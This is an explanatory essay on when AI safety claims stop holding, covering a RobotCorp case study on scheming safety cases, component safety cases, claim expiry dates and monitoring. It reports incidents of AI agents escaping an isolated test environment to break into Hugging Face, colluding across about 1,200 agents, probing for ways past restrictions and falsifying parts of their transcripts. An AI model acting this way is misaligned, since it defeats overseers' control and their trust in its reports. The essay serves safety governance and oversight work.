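METR agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of July. By October, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which that agreement didn't cover. Every safety claim is similarly limited to one system in one setting for one period.

A safety claim may still be true after the system, the setting or the period changes, but the evidence for it is about the earlier deployment. Readers should therefore be less confident in the claim, and how much less depends on which sub-claims the change affects.

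### Changes that matter for an agent

For the coding-agent company, five changes matter most:

| Change | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Whether the tests represent the agent as deployed |
| New tools or permissions | Whether the permissions still exclude every sensitive system |
| More users | The overall 0.1% figure, because the agent does more tasks |
| Longer tasks | Whether monitoring flags serious misconduct often enough |
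| Less human review | Whether staff respond before harm becomes irreversible |

Customers can easily miss a new version of a model. In August, OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name, while some products kept using the July version. OpenAI assessed the new version separately, gave it the same risk level and kept the same safeguards. That is a sound way to carry a safety claim forward, but a customer who looked only at the name wouldn't have known that anything needed reassessing.

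More users raise the risk even if the agent behaves as before. If the company signs up ten times as many customers and the agent does a million tasks in six months instead of 100,000, the claimed 0.1% chance of serious harm rises to about 1% at the same failure rate. The new customers will probably also bring tasks unlike the ones in the tests.

Longer tasks can bring out behaviour that short tests don't show. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually even though the whole sequence wasn't. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews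 whole sessions.

Human review often becomes less thorough without anyone deciding that it should. A person who has approved 500 harmless changes in a row may approve the next one without reading it. The written procedure stays the same, so an auditor who checked only the paperwork would find nothing wrong.

### A safety case that did not transfer

When a safety claim is carried to another company, almost everything about the deployment can change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through an example with an invented firm, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. The chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, and it hopes to cover the new risk of scheming with Google DeepMind's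 published safety case. A team of four played the firm's safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks.

They found that RobotCorp couldn't rely on DeepMind's case:

- **It covered a different deployment.** DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google.
- **It assumed Google's oversight.** RobotCorp would get the model, but not the people and systems that watch it at Google.
- **It had unresolved defeaters.** DeepMind had listed some itself, and outside reviewers had added more.
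- **It allowed too much harm.** The reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

DeepMind could have fixed the third problem with better evidence, but not the other three. A $500 million accident at RobotCorp would be fifty times the firm's limit but would not contradict DeepMind's claim. RobotCorp also had to worry about physical injuries, which might happen years after the agent wrote the code, and about mistakes as well as scheming.

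### RobotCorp's own argument

The team wrote a new top-level claim: the chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They then divided up the allowed risk:

1. Harm from human malice gets 1 in 20,000, and a separate safety case would cover it.
2. Harm from the agent's mistakes gets 1 in 40,000, also in a separate case.
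3. Harm from scheming gets the remaining 1 in 40,000. It could reach people through the robots' code, or the agent could damage the firm's own systems directly.

The argument about the robots' code has three supports. The first is DeepMind's inability argument, which the team expects to drop. The second is physical limits on the robots, which apply no matter what the software does. The third is checking every change before it enters the robots' software, in ways that don't depend on a human reviewer outsmarting the agent. If the checks miss something, the physical limits should still prevent an injury.

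This argument is better for RobotCorp than the borrowed one because it is about RobotCorp's robots and staff, but it is only a draft. The provisional figure for harm through the robots' code uses up the whole 1 in 40,000, leaving nothing for direct damage to the firm's systems. Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the firm has yet to gather evidence for its new controls.

The team therefore changed the question for the head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building and testing the controls. An unfinished safety case can support that decision, because the firm can stop the project later and lose only money. Treating approval of the budget as approval of the agent would be a mistake.

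### Safety cases for components

RobotCorp's difficulty is common because most companies that deploy agents buy the model from somebody else. In other industries, the maker of a safety-critical part tells buyers what they may assume about it. A car manufacturer, for instance, can buy a part whose maker didn't know which car it would go into. The maker states the assumptions under which the part is safe, and the manufacturer checks that the car satisfies them.

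The RobotCorp study calls for AI developers to supply a *component safety case* along the same lines. It would include:

- the conditions under which the claim about the model holds, and what the customer must do to meet them
- the known ways in which the model can fail, with enough about their likelihood for the customer to judge whether its own controls can cope
- test results that help the customer decide how capable an adversary its controls must withstand, tied to an identified configuration of the model

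A true inability case would be the easiest to pass on to customers, but according to the study, such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. A case showing that a model is aligned would serve customers just as well, but the study identifies none. Customers therefore have to write their own control arguments, which proved hard in the trial.

A developer might respond by listing conditions so strict that no customer could meet them, mainly to avoid blame. Even that would be more useful than listing none. If the claim held only when a person approved every action, the coding-agent company would know that it couldn't apply the claim to its unattended overnight jobs. Because many agents run on the same few models, a handful of component cases could also help many deployers.

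### Understanding a case as well as having one

A company can now use AI to produce a long, plausible safety case that nobody there understands. The RobotCorp study argues that whoever makes the decision has to understand the argument, the system, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would respond to a change, challenge it, and revise it.

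The study suggests ways to test whether an executive understands the safety case. An expert can plant an error in it and ask the executive to find it, or the executive can explain the risks in one page to a production-line worker, who then answers questions about them. In the prediction test, which matters most for judging whether a claim still holds, the expert proposes a change, such as an untested model update, and the executive has to say which parts of the argument it weakens. An executive who can do this is more likely to notice when a claim has lapsed.

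No executive can understand everything in a large case. The study therefore includes a "residual-incomprehension register", a list of what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. These entries come from the RobotCorp trial:

| Item | How well the decision-maker grasps it | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5's internal architecture | Its role only | No |
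| How well the oversight controls perform | Its role only | Yes |
| How the team arrived at 1 in 10,000 | Not at all | Yes |

The first gap is harmless. For the other two, the decision-maker must learn more, give good reasons for relying on someone who understands, or decline to decide. Unlike a gap statement, which lists what the company hasn't shown, this register can include things the company has shown but the executive hasn't understood.

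The researchers designed these tests but didn't try them, so nobody knows yet how well they work. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped build the argument. The study leaves open what to do in a large firm, where the chief executive may rely on a technical chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

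### How a claim can name its own end

Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that cover only a "deployment window", because engineers in older industries keep their safety cases current. A case that a company writes for a launch date can easily become what the safety researcher Tim Kelly criticised in 2008 as "safety case shelf-ware". But a developer can set an expiry date and still keep its claim current until then. RobotCorp does this for the three months its claim lasts, repeating its tests whenever something relevant changes.

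The coding-agent company could write the limits into its claim:

> This claim covers version 4 of the agent, with the tools and permissions listed below, for up to 100,000 tasks of no more than two hours each. A person approves every change to a live system. The claim ends on 30 September. If we change any of these conditions, it ends at once, and the agent loses access to live systems until we have repeated the tests. If the agent or its underlying model gets into a system without permission, anywhere, we will reopen the claim. Our head of security will decide within a day whether the agent keeps running.

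An expiry date protects readers against changes that nobody notices. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something important changes without the company realising. The claim then has an 86% chance of still describing the deployment after three months, and a 74% chance after six. A company whose agent changes quickly should therefore choose an early date.

The stated conditions deal with changes that the company notices. RobotCorp ties its claim to a model version, the software around the model and a set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent must pass the tests again before it can add code to the product, though it may still propose code in the meantime. The study compares this with ISO 26262 and UL 4600, which impose similar duties when someone modifies a system. But one member of the team worried that the agent would become more capable as it got to know the code and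 its reviewers, without any change that would trigger a new test.

An incident can show that a safety claim was wrong from the beginning. For example, Anthropic's discovery about its biological-weapons filters led it to retroactively raise its February rating for that risk. Otherwise, its reports are meant to apply only for a short time, since a new one appears every few months and the August misalignment assessment covers only current models.

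Risk accumulates each time a claim is renewed. If RobotCorp renewed its claim every three months for ten years, and the chance of unacceptable harm was 1 in 10,000 each time, the chance over the ten years would be about 1 in 250. An executive who approves each renewal separately may never see that figure. Some risk would remain even if RobotCorp stopped the agent, because the agent's code would still be running in robots that customers had already bought.

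### What OpenAI claimed before July 21

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what should happen to a developer's claims after a serious incident. In June, OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol and rated its cyber risk below "Critical", the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Sol had found bugs in two web browsers but hadn't built a complete attack "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that such tests couldn't capture every way of using the model or combining it with other tools.

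OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) reported that in cybersecurity tests, Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. It also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In a July 20 post about long-running models, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier.

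The day after its July 20 statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, in an environment it described as "highly isolated" (OpenAI, 2026). The main break-in had begun on July 11, two days after the system card came out. The July 20 statement may still have been accurate, because OpenAI hasn't said that the long-running model was involved. But a reader could easily have taken the statement as reassurance about OpenAI's agents in general.

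### Which claims the incident reopened

The incident refuted the claim that the test environment kept models away from the internet. It also exposed a gap in monitoring, because OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use of its models, and hadn't extended it to every run with tools. OpenAI now requires monitors for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as Sol. The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing as the runs they monitor.

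OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack.

Whether Sol still belonged below "Critical" is less clear. An unreleased research model did most of the damage and Sol played a smaller part, so the incident doesn't refute the rating, but it does give a reason to doubt the tests behind the rating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they achieved things that none could have managed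 alone, so a test of one agent could understate what many agents can do.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) repeated that Sol had been assessed below "Critical" but did not discuss whether the incident affected that assessment. In July, the company had promised to take the incident to the internal bodies that oversee such ratings. Readers should have treated the rating as unsettled until the company published those bodies' reasoning.

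In the same post, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that wasn't involved in the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that level, and that it paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

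If the coding-agent company uses Sol, it should reopen its own claim too, though the incident is only indirect evidence about its product. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests. It later found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. The coding-agent company puts its own software around the model, so it can't assume it gets the same reduction. It should also check what its agent does when a task is impossible, because 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with one another came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

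### Early signs and later checks

OpenAI had reasons to re-examine its claim about isolation well before July 21. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, fixed the problems it knew about and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that incident didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. An alert on July 19 led staff to discover the break-in.

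A commitment to reopen a safety claim after an incident only works if somebody recognises the incident and has the authority to stop the work. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

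METR's investigation helps explain what the agents did, but it can't support a renewed claim that OpenAI's environment is safe. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of the break-in. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

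METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under test had falsified small parts of the record. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident affected some judgement calls in drafting the report, but it stands by its main conclusions.

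METR has since urged AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would also have to disclose the incidents, because a customer can't reopen a claim over an incident it never hears about. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it. The coding-agent company should therefore ask for prompt notice of incidents in its contract with the model's developer.
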